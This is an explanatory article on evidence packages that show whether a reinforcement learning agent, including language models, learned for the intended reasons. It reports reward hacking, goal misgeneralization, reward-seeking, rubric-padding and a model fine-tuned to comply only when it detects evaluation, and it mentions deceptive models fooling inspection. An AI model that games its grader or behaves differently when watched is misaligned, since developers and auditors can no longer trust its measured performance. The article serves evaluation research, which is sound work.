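# Evidence Packages for Reinforcement Learning Systems: Showing That an Agent Learned for the Intended Reasons

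## What an evidence package contains and what it must show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and changes to earn higher rewards later. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games and control robots and, more recently, language models that solve mathematical problems and write software. An evidence package contains the developers' claims about such a system and the records, tests and files they put together to support those claims. A log is enough to establish that the reward went up during training. It is much harder to establish that the system improved because it learned what its designers intended, since the log would look the same if it had learned something else that earned the same reward.

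### Reinforcement learning, step by step

The learner is the *agent*. Its *environment* is the task setting in which it acts, including any tools it can use and the *grader*, the program or model that scores its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a repeating cycle in which the agent chooses an action using its *policy*, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent takes that observation into account when it acts again. The policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at a task, from first observation to outcome. The *training reward* is the number the grader outputs, and training pushes up the average total reward per trajectory. In long tasks, later rewards usually count for less because a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is no larger than 1.

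*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) has become the standard example. The agents played seven games on an emulator of the Atari 2600, an early home console. Each agent received the last four screen frames, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and chose from between 4 and 18 joystick actions. The reward was the change in the game score. A neural network estimated Q(*s*, *a*), the total discounted future reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. The policy was to take the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε the agent chose an action at random, so that it kept trying actions whose value it had not yet learned. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

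The agent learned through the *update*. The training program stored each step as a situation, an action, a reward and a next situation. It then drew 32 stored steps at random and adjusted the network so that Q(*s*, *a*) moved towards *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*), which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. After 10 million frames, the method outperformed all previous approaches on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the policy at one point in training, and a *seed* is the number that fixes a run's randomness, such as which random moves the agent tries.

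Even in this simple case, the training reward did not quite match what the researchers cared about. Scores differ greatly in scale from game to game, so during training they replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1, but they tested on the unmodified games. An agent that collects many small prizes and one that collects as many large prizes earn the same training reward but very different scores.

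When the agent is a language model, the observation is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the trajectory is the whole response, often with a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. Training begins from a *starting model* that has already learned from a large body of text, whereas the Atari networks began with random weights.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, for training in which a short program checks each answer. Training at the time more commonly used a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. For a school mathematics problem, the RLVR program extracts the final number in the response and compares it with a stored *reference solution*; for a programming task, it can run unit tests. *Tulu 3* maximizes *v* − β·KL, where *v* is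 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

The update is easiest to follow in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As Murphy explains, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right and a right answer earns 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every token of the right answers more probable and every token of the wrong answers less so. If all eight are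 right, or all eight wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The calculation doesn't use any information about how the model reached an answer, so a lucky guess that matches the stored number gets the same advantage as an answer reached by sound reasoning.

### The five claims

A write-up of a training run may make any of five claims, which run from weak to strong:

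1. The training reward rose.
2. Performance on the real task rose.
3. The reward signal caused the rise.
4. The agent solves the task in the intended way.
5. The agent's behaviour tracks the intended goal and not the grader.

Training curves, which plot reward against training steps, are evidence that the reward rose, but of little else. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In a milder case from *Tulu 3*, a weaker and a stronger starting model reached the same training reward on school mathematics, but starting from the stronger one usually gave better test results.

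To claim that performance on the real task rose, developers need *held-out tests*, which are evaluations on tasks or conditions not used in training or tuning, and they need to run them on the starting model too. The smaller *Tulu 3* model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But its average over twelve benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score stayed at 93.5%. A claim of improvement therefore has to name the task and the model. The Atari results were even narrower. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that had learned one game could not play another well. The choice of checkpoint also matters. The *Tulu 3* developers tested the smaller model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best overall performance on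 MATH and IFEval, two of the benchmarks they then reported. The gains on those two were 1.7 and 1.3 points, and part of them may come from selecting the checkpoint by its scores on the same benchmarks.

A rise in performance does not show that the reward caused it, because the starting model may already have had the ability and almost any further training might have brought it out. DeepSeek-R1-Zero attracted attention when it seemed to develop longer reasoning and self-reflection spontaneously during training. Murphy reports that many researchers dispute that reinforcement learning caused these behaviours, because the starting model had already seen text with such reasoning, and the behaviours did not appear when researchers applied reinforcement learning to a model without that background. The evidence about cause comes from ablations and control runs. An *ablation* repeats the training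 or evaluation with one component removed or changed. A *control run* uses a reward that lacks the information under study, such as a random reward. If scores rise just as much with a random reward, the gain did not depend on rewarding correct answers. *Tulu 3* includes an ablation of the reward, in which the program's verdict alone gave better results on GSM8K than the verdict plus a reward model's score. This comparison shows which of two informative rewards worked better, but not what an uninformative reward would have done.

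To show that an agent solves the task in the intended way, an evidence package must rule out *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader or the environment. Mnih and colleagues mention an early instance in which an evolutionary method, trained repeatedly on identical, deterministic runs of Atari games, found strategies that exploited design flaws in several of them. The scores were real, and retesting on the same games would have confirmed them. With automatic graders, the flaw is often that the grader accepts some wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that as a model produces such answers more often, its average reward can rise while its performance on the intended task declines.

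*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect with language models as graders. The weaker of two graders agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, and the stronger on 92%. Under the weaker grader, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score for the same policy rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger grader reduced the problem but did not remove it. Such experiments need a better judge to compare against. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) observes that the true reward for an individual attempt is normally unavailable, so researchers infer hacking indirectly from later evaluations, held-out suites or anecdote. The practical response is an audit, in which people or programs examine the grader and the environment for flaws and read trajectories to see how the agent obtained its reward.

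Passing all of these audits does not show that an agent's behaviour tracks the intended goal. If the grader is good, doing the task properly also earns the best score, so training trajectories look the same whether the agent has learned to do the task or to score well. To distinguish the two, an investigator has to vary what the agent believes about its grader. For example, a coding agent might read in one version of a task that the grader only checks whether the program runs, and in another that it checks every result, with the same user request in both. If the agent takes care over the results only in the second version, its behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader, which is called *reward-seeking*. A related failure, *goal misgeneralization*, involves no beliefs about graders. The agent competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training,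 and changing the task conditions reveals the difference.

### The items and their files

Each claim thus has its own item in the package, and each item needs files that allow somebody else to check it.

| Claim | Item in the package | Files it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward rose | Training curves | Reward logs for every run, including failed ones; configuration, code version and seeds |
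| Performance on the real task rose | Held-out tests | Starting and final checkpoints; test tasks with their version; evaluation script and sampling settings; the output and score for every task |
| The reward signal caused the rise | Ablations and control runs | A configuration for each variant, so that a reader can see what differs; logs, checkpoints and test outputs for each |
| The agent solves the task in the intended way | Audits of the grader, environment and trajectories | Grader code, or its prompt and model version; reference solutions; a runnable environment; complete trajectories with rewards; the auditors' criteria and labels |
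| Behaviour tracks the intended goal and not the grader | Tests of what the behaviour responds to | Matched task versions that differ in one fact; trajectories from each; the scoring rule; the checkpoints under test |

Some of these files are easy to overlook. *RoboSeed* (2026) proposes a list of artefacts for releases of robot-control models, which includes retries and exclusion rules so that readers can check how many attempts a success rate is based on. If developers report 90 successes in 100 attempts but left out 50 further failures as technical faults, the success rate over all attempts is 60%, not 90%. The list also includes failure videos and untested hypotheses.

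A complete package can be large. The archive for the fairly small experiments in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) has 584 files totaling 4.7 gigabytes. It holds the full training traces, a ledger of every update and the checkpoints. A separate bundle holds the compact results with hashes (short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file). The full set of trajectories for a large language model would be far bigger, and developers may have safety or commercial reasons to withhold some of it.

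### Who reads the package

Reviewers of a scientific paper need to check that the reported numbers follow from the experiments and that the conclusions follow from the numbers. This requires the raw outputs behind each score, the number of runs, and proof that the starting model had the same prompts and number of attempts as the trained one. Reviewers do not always get these. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) reproduces the checklist used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The checklist asks whether a paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, but it does not require code. Detailed instructions or access to a hosted model can be enough.

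Developers deciding on a release have a narrower question, whether this checkpoint is fit to ship. They must be able to confirm that the evidence concerns that checkpoint. In *Tulu 3*, every final model came from a point before the end of its run, so the last part of each training curve describes a policy that was not released. Verma recommends fixing the conditions for promotion before the run starts, including a held-out test of at least 500 samples and a gain over the starting model larger than the variation between seeds. In a large company, several groups take part in the decision. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. People at the later stages are unlikely to open a trajectory file, so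 they depend on a summary that somebody else can trace back to the trajectory files.

Outside auditors cannot rely on the developer's selection of evidence. They should be able to reproduce the developer's test results and then run their own tests, which requires access to the checkpoint, the grader and the environment, and the freedom to draw their own sample of trajectories. Regulators are another audience. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and mitigates risks for models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. It covers catastrophic and systemic risk, and a finding about why a training run succeeded would be only one input to such an assessment.

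No agreed standard covers the whole package, but several documents cover parts of it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a living document that tracks what a system optimizes and the assumptions behind that choice. The *RoboSeed* list covers files, and the NeurIPS checklist covers disclosure. Assurance cases, a format from safety engineering, link a claim to its evidence through an explicit argument. For language models, the closest is the minimum standard in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which requires equal sampling budgets, at least three seeds, measures of calibration and abstention, and a check for test questions that leaked into the training data. Its requirements all concern the size and reliability of the gain. A report could meet all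 of them and offer no evidence on whether the agent works in the intended way or follows its grader.

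## What it means to learn for the intended reasons

An agent has learned for the intended reasons if its behaviour depends on the intended goal and not on something that merely accompanied the goal during training. Such an agent would still follow the goal if the two no longer occurred together. An agent can score well without meeting this condition in at least six ways, which need different fixes. For example, rewriting the reward doesn't help an agent that stopped exploring too early, and training longer can make the problem worse if the reward is wrong.

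### Six ways to get a good score

A *misspecified reward* is a mistake by the designers in which the behaviour that would earn the most training reward is not the behaviour they want, even if no agent has found that behaviour yet. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. A waiting state has a reward of 0, an intermediate state has a reward of −1, and a goal state has a large reward *M*, after which the agent goes back to waiting. The agent can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, so designers might give that state a small positive reward, say *M*/20. Suppose *M* is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full circuit then takes about 102 steps and has a true return of 19, or 0.19 per step. Under the mistaken reward, the circuit earns 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns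 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward therefore stays there forever, and its true return is −1 per step, the worst possible.

*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent exploits a flaw in the grader or the environment. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the course. A misspecified reward makes hacking possible, but the agent still has to find the flaw.

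*Goal misgeneralization* can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets three conditions for it: in a new setting, the agent must still be capable of the intended goal, its behaviour must not fit that goal, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. One of the paper's agents earned +1 for each apple it collected and −1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing, but a shield destroyed the monster that ran into it. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, then tested it on 200-step episodes, changing nothing else. Later in the longer episodes the monsters were often all gone, yet the agent went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. The usual example is the CoinRun agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which headed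 for the end of the level even after researchers had moved the coin elsewhere. An agent that breaks down doesn't count. When Shah and colleagues turned another agent's view upside down, it got stuck and pursued nothing in particular.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) treats *reward-seeking* as a matter of degree: a model seeks reward to the extent that it has some internal representation of its grader and lets its beliefs about what that grader rewards shape how it behaves. The paper excludes the boat, which got its points without any awareness of a grader. It also allows the degree to vary between kinds of task, so a model might seek reward when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. More varied training can fix goal misgeneralization, as it did for the shield collector once the training episodes lasted 100 steps.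 It may not fix reward-seeking, because a policy that correctly predicts what the grader will reward does well in every environment that has a grader.

An *under-trained shortcut* is behaviour the agent found early in training and never improved on. It can look exactly like reward hacking, but the intended behaviour would have earned more under the reward the designers wrote.

Finally, there may be a *gain only in the measurement*, where the reported number rises but the agent is no better at the task, for example because the model now puts its answers in a form that the scoring program can read. Such a gain is not always easy to distinguish from reward hacking. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes an automatic search for better prompts in which one revision raised the share of explanations that a judge model passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt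 had adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. The result was a gain only in the measurement, but its cause was reward hacking.

| Failure | Where the fault lies | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | The reward as written | Some unintended behaviour earns more than the intended behaviour |
| Reward hacking | A flaw in the grader or environment, and the agent's use of it | Trajectories in which the reward came through the flaw |
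| Goal misgeneralization | What the agent learned from correct rewards | New conditions in which the agent competently pursues something else |
| Reward-seeking | The agent's reliance on beliefs about its grader | Behaviour that changes with those beliefs while the task stays the same |
| Under-trained shortcut | Too little exploration or training | The intended behaviour would earn more than the agent's own |
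| Gain only in the measurement | The evaluation | The gain disappears under equal prompts, attempts and scoring |

### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is what training pushes up. Write *J*(π) for the expected return of a policy π, meaning the average total reward it earns. The proxy is *hackable* if the agent could move from some policy π to another policy π′ such that

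*J*_proxy(π′) > *J*_proxy(π) and *J*_true(π′) < *J*_true(π).

In words, raising the proxy's expected return can lower the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the designers reward only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but has a true value of 2. If they reward both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe. Any improvement on it then means at least one more rewarded room is cleaned, which makes up for the kitchen if the robot stops cleaning it.

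That safety depends on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it uncleaned. Suppose it may also act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable. In any finite environment where the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so small changes in the probabilities can trade a little of what the proxy rewards for a little of what it leaves out. Unless the two rewards agree on every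 such trade, some trade will raise one and lower the other. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy are considered.

Developers therefore can't expect to show that a practical grader is unhackable. But Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments in which deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five settings out of nine. Their definition also counts rewards as hackable when the problem is harmless in practice. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because the robot could in principle solve climate change and score badly on dishes, but no training run will produce that behavior.

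*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what developers can test. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. In an evidence package, the starting model can serve as the base policy, so the warning sign would be worse performance on the real task than the starting model's. This test would miss a run like Wahi's, where the score rose sharply but task performance did not change.

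Wahi therefore recommends reporting both returns separately. One can also report the gap between them, *J*_proxy − *J*_true, if they use the same scale. A gap by itself proves little, because a grader that adds five points to every answer has a gap of five and still ranks all answers correctly. A gap that has grown during training is more informative, because it suggests that training has favoured the grader's mistakes.

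### The same behaviour from opposite causes

A 5-by-5 grid world in Jueng's *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a browser tool for teaching, shows how easily an observer can misread an agent. The agent starts in one corner and receives +10 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away. It receives −0.1 for every step before the last, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95. Two cells, each four steps from the start, are pits that end the episode. Falling into one normally gives −10, but students can edit that number.

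The trained agent headed for a pit with all ten seeds when the pit reward was +5, and again with all ten when it was +20. A student watching the agent would probably conclude both times that the reward was wrong and that the agent was exploiting it.

The discounted returns lead to a different conclusion. The route to the goal gives a reward of −0.1 on each of seven steps and then +10, for a discounted return of 6.38. The route to a pit gives −0.1 on each of three steps and then the pit reward *R*, for a return of 0.857*R* − 0.285. The two are equal at *R* = 7.774. When *R* is +5, the pit route returns only about 4.0, so the best policy under the written reward still goes to the goal. The agent missed that policy because the pit is closer and ends the episode, so it rarely got far enough to learn the goal's value. This shortcut comes from under-training, and the remedy is more exploration.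 When *R* is +20, the pit route returns 16.86 and is optimal. In that case the agent has learned the written reward correctly, and the designers need to change that reward. Jueng admits to having first mistaken the +5 case for reward hacking.

Jueng confirmed the diagnosis by computing the optimal policy with value iteration, which recalculates the value of every cell from its neighbours until the values stop changing. This is easy with 25 cells but infeasible for a language model that writes software. Developers can often use a weaker check that doesn't require the optimal policy. They take a trajectory that does the task as intended, such as a reference solution, and score it with the training grader. If it earns more than the agent's own behaviour, the agent hasn't maximized the written reward, and the problem is exploration or the amount of training. If it earns less, the reward is wrong.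 In the grid world, this means comparing 6.38 with 4.0 in one case and with 16.86 in the other. With a pass-or-fail grader, the two may well score the same, in which case the grader doesn't favour the intended behaviour.

### The argument from identical behaviour

The check works because the agent visibly did something its designers did not want. The harder case is an agent that has behaved well throughout training. The argument that its good behaviour cannot establish its reasons has three premises and a conclusion:

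1. Two policies can act identically on every training input and differently on others.
2. Any record of behaviour on the training inputs would then be the same for both.
3. A record that would be the same for both cannot show which of them the training produced.
4. Evidence about an agent's reasons must therefore come from changed conditions, from changed training, or from inspection of the policy's internals.

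The shield collector makes the first premise plausible. While monsters are present, "collect shields" and "collect shields as long as there are monsters" lead to the same actions. Mallen makes the same point about more capable systems in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. An AI that wants reward, an AI that wants long-term power and cooperates in order to be deployed, and an AI with a mix of habits that suit its training tasks could all show the same best-scoring behaviour in training.

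The second premise requires the same behaviour, not just equal scores. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) states that a metric fails to identify a property if two policies score the same on the metric but differ in the property. It proposes analysing trajectories, which is often enough. If one coding agent fixed the bug and another edited the tests, both may pass, but their trajectories would show the difference. This method cannot distinguish two policies whose trajectories are also the same.

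*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem about evaluations. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, that policies may respond to signs of being evaluated, and that some pair of policies agrees on everything the evaluator sees but differs elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test based on behaviour in that evaluation can tell the two policies apart, even with more data of the same kind. The result depends mostly on the last assumption, and the theorem does not establish that training is likely to produce the bad policy in the pair. To show that such a policy can exist in practice, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which then complied perfectly when prompts carried explicit signs of an evaluation and diverged when prompts with the same meaning lacked them.

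The third premise allows for background knowledge. Shah and colleagues note that a learning algorithm's built-in tendencies will usually make one candidate policy much more likely than the other. Developers may have good grounds for expecting the intended policy, but they should state that those grounds come from what they know about the algorithm and the starting model.

Of the three sources of evidence in the conclusion, changed conditions are the most direct. An investigator separates the intended goal from a suspected substitute and observes which one the agent follows. Højmark and colleagues do this with beliefs, by fine-tuning copies of a model on documents that imply opposite things about what its grader rewards. Changing the training instead tests what caused the agent to learn what it did. Shah and colleagues suggest that inspecting a model's internals might one day allow developers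 to select models that produce good outputs for good reasons, though they warn that a deceptive model might deceive the inspection tools as well. A model's written reasoning can't replace this inspection because it is part of the model's output, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them.

New tests are also finite, so some pair of policies will always agree on all of them. But a test can rule out a particular policy. The 200-step episodes showed that the shield collector had not learned the intended policy, because they often continued after the monsters were gone. The researchers would have learned very little from another thousand 25-step episodes.

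### Objections

A sceptic may say that neural networks don't have reasons, and that the word is shorthand for how a system would behave in various cases. Several of the researchers cited here would agree. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, call a motivation "just a model of the AI's input-output behavior". Shah and colleagues likewise define goals without requiring any internal representation of them. The argument still holds on this reading, because the shorthand covers cases outside training and the training record doesn't. If anything, the reading makes it easier to test the claim that an agent learned for the intended reasons. It can't distinguish between two policies that would act alike in every possible case, but an evidence package doesn't need to. Reward-seeking fits less neatly, since Højmark and colleagues' definition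 mentions representing the grader, but they measure how much behaviour changes with the system's beliefs.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes the suspicion that trained agents seek reward, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to recognize rubbish, grab it and drop it in. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them when it acted. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show that agents seek reward either. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

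This is a good reason not to assume reward-seeking by default, but it doesn't justify assuming that the agent learned the intended goal, since the red object is equally well supported. Turner also limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and had not yet analysed training that starts from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, which can produce reasoning about graders from the outset. Højmark and colleagues have since found that reward-seeking increased during a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, so it does occur, at least in a run without safety training, though how common it is remains an empirical question.

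An agent's reasons don't matter in practice if deployment resembles training closely enough, because two policies that act alike on the training inputs will then also act alike in use. For a program that sorts the same kind of parcel every day, good performance data may be all anybody needs. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound that indicates how close the resemblance has to be. Let *V* be the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between evaluation and deployment, and let *I* be the information that the agent's observations carry about which of the two it is in. Then *V* ≤ √(2*I*). If the observations carry no information, behaviour cannot differ. When both settings are equally likely, certainty about the setting corresponds to *I* = 0.69 in natural units. An *I* of 0.01, less than 2% of that, allows some behaviour to be up to 14 percentage points more common in deployment than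 in evaluation.

Developers who rely on deployment resembling training also have to know which features of training mattered. Often those features never varied, so nobody thought to record them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants when the user wants video calls. Sometimes the agent changes the conditions itself, as the shield collector did by destroying the monsters. For a reward-seeking agent, the relevant change may be that nobody is grading it any more, which is true of much ordinary use.

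## Training curves and the number of runs behind them

A training curve usually plots the average training reward of the latest batch of trajectories against the number of updates, or steps. A rising curve is evidence that the optimizer works, but not that the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi et al., 2026) derives an equation for the average reward during GRPO training. The equation fitted the reward curves of three language models with an R² of at least 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its inputs are optimizer settings, such as the learning rate and momentum, and one measured property of the training dynamics, none of which depends on whether the grader is right.

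### Which curves to keep

An evidence package therefore needs several curves from the same run, on the same step axis.

| Curve | What it measures | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward, by component | The average of each term in the reward | Which term produced the rise |
| Held-out score | Performance on tasks outside training, at regular intervals and preferably under a better grader | Whether the task improved too, and when it stopped improving |
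| Response length | Average length, and the share of responses that hit the limit | Padding, or answers that end before they are complete |
| Entropy | How evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens | A policy narrowing to a few stock responses |
| Divergence from the starting model | The average KL between the two models' output probabilities | How far training has moved the policy |
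| Groups with equal rewards | The share of problems on which every sampled answer earned the same | Whether GRPO has anything to learn from |
| Detected hacking rate | The share of trajectories that a monitor flags as exploits | When an exploit appeared and how fast it spread |

These curves change at different times. In Verma's runs, entropy moved early, divergence from the starting model later, and reward and held-out scores last, roughly 50 to 100 steps after the model changed. Ten steps of flat reward are therefore no reason to stop a run. If the reward stays flat for longer, rewards within most groups are equal, and the held-out score is also flat, the run has no learning signal left, and the developers need different problems or a different reward. If rewards within the groups still vary, the model may be improving in ways that the scores do not yet reflect.

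Divergence from the starting model is easy to overinterpret. As Wahi points out, a policy can move a long way in directions where the grader is accurate. It can also move only slightly and still become much more likely to produce an exploit that the starting model produced occasionally.

### When the proxy and the true score part

The most informative comparison is between the score that training pushes up and a better measure of the task. Write *g*(π) = *J*_proxy(π) − *J*_true(π) for the gap between the two on a common scale, π₀ for the starting model and π_*t* for the policy after *t* steps. The change in the gap since the start of training is

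*g*(π_*t*) − *g*(π₀) = [*J*_proxy(π_*t*) − *J*_proxy(π₀)] − [*J*_true(π_*t*) − *J*_true(π₀)],

which is the gain on the proxy minus the gain on the task. This single number loses information: the gap grows by 8 points if the proxy gains 10 and the task gains 2, and it grows by the same 8 if the proxy gains 2 and the task loses 6. A package should therefore plot both scores as well as the gap, and state what stands in for the true score, such as expert review, independent tests or a stronger grader.

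The quantitative study of this divergence began with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They found that as a policy is optimized against a learned reward model, true quality rises, peaks and then declines while the reward model's score continues to climb. Wahi cites later work on choosing among sampled answers, where true quality under an imperfect proxy may also improve throughout, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover.

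In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, about 30 on average in their medical training data. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marks as satisfied. They trained language models with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Both the training judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive for training.

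For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On the training prompts, the reward averaged 98% over steps 400 to 600, so a package with only the reward curve would have made the run look like a near-complete success.

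A constant error in either judge could not have made one curve fall as the other rose, but the stronger judge's errors might have changed with the policy's style. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at the responses and at individual criteria. Late in training, the responses were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. At step 600, the training judge marked 87.7% of the medical criteria as met, and the stronger judge rejected nearly half of those. Only 2.5% of criteria were accepted by the stronger judge but rejected by the training judge.

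The decline on medical questions is small, and chance alone would raise the peak somewhat because it is the highest of about 30 evaluations. Scientific questions give firmer evidence of a decline. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on them under the stronger judge fell by about 22 points from its peak, to roughly 46% at step 600, and by late in training every response reached the length limit. Scores for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters also fell after their peaks in both subjects.

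Verma's search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions with the help of a search tool, shows the value of logging each component of the reward. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms. Two rewarded F1, the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, and grounding in the retrieved passages. The other three penalized excessive tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Around step 500, the agent's average exact-match score, the share of held-out questions it answered exactly as in the reference, was 26.8%. By step 1,000 it was 19.9%, although the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding measure stood at about 88%. The agent could do well on the four behavioural terms without finding the right answer, so the total reward alone did not show that accuracy had fallen.

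The run collapsed at step 1,302, when responses grew until the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggested that the reward, not the limit, was the cause. Verma then multiplied the behavioural terms by F1·σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. This factor is 0.73 for a perfect answer and 0 for one that shares nothing with the reference, so good search habits no longer add reward to a completely wrong answer. Verma reports that the hacking then stopped. The repair does not suit tasks so hard that F1 is nearly always zero, because the agent would almost never get any reward.

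Developers can also check whether the training and held-out curves level off together. In the simplest case of Ghosh and colleagues' model, the average reward *p* approaches a plateau *p*\* according to

*p*(*t*) = *p*\* − (*p*\* − *p*₀)e^(−λ*t*),

where *p*₀ is the reward at the start and λ sets the speed. Fitting the same formula to the held-out score gives a second value of λ. If the held-out score reaches its plateau much sooner, the later rise in reward came from something that does not carry over to new tasks, such as memorized problems or an exploit. Ghosh and colleagues list this decoupling among four failures that a reward curve alone cannot separate. The others are groups with equal rewards, a policy that concentrates on too few responses, and unstable training.

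The formula cannot describe a score that peaks and then falls, so a poor fit to the held-out curve is also a warning. A good match between the curves is weaker evidence, because the same faulty grader may have scored both. In the medical experiment, the training judge's score on held-out prompts kept rising with the training reward, and only the stronger judge's score revealed the problem.

### Variation between runs and within a test

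All the curves so far come from single runs, and another run with a different seed would have produced somewhat different curves. A final score also depends on which questions are in the test. These two sources of variation are easy to confuse, and many reports give error bars that cover only the variation from the questions.

If a model answers a share *p* of *m* questions correctly, the 95% interval for the error from the questions extends about 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*) on either side. Near 50% accuracy, that is 16 points for 36 questions, 4.4 for 500 and 3.1 for 1,000. Verma had been choosing between checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on a set of trivia questions but 55.6% when the test grew to 500 questions. Even with 500 questions per dataset, two later evaluations of another search-agent checkpoint gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has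 not resolved the difference. That difference is about as large as the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% in the hacking run, so the fall is persuasive mainly because there is an obvious way the reward could have caused it.

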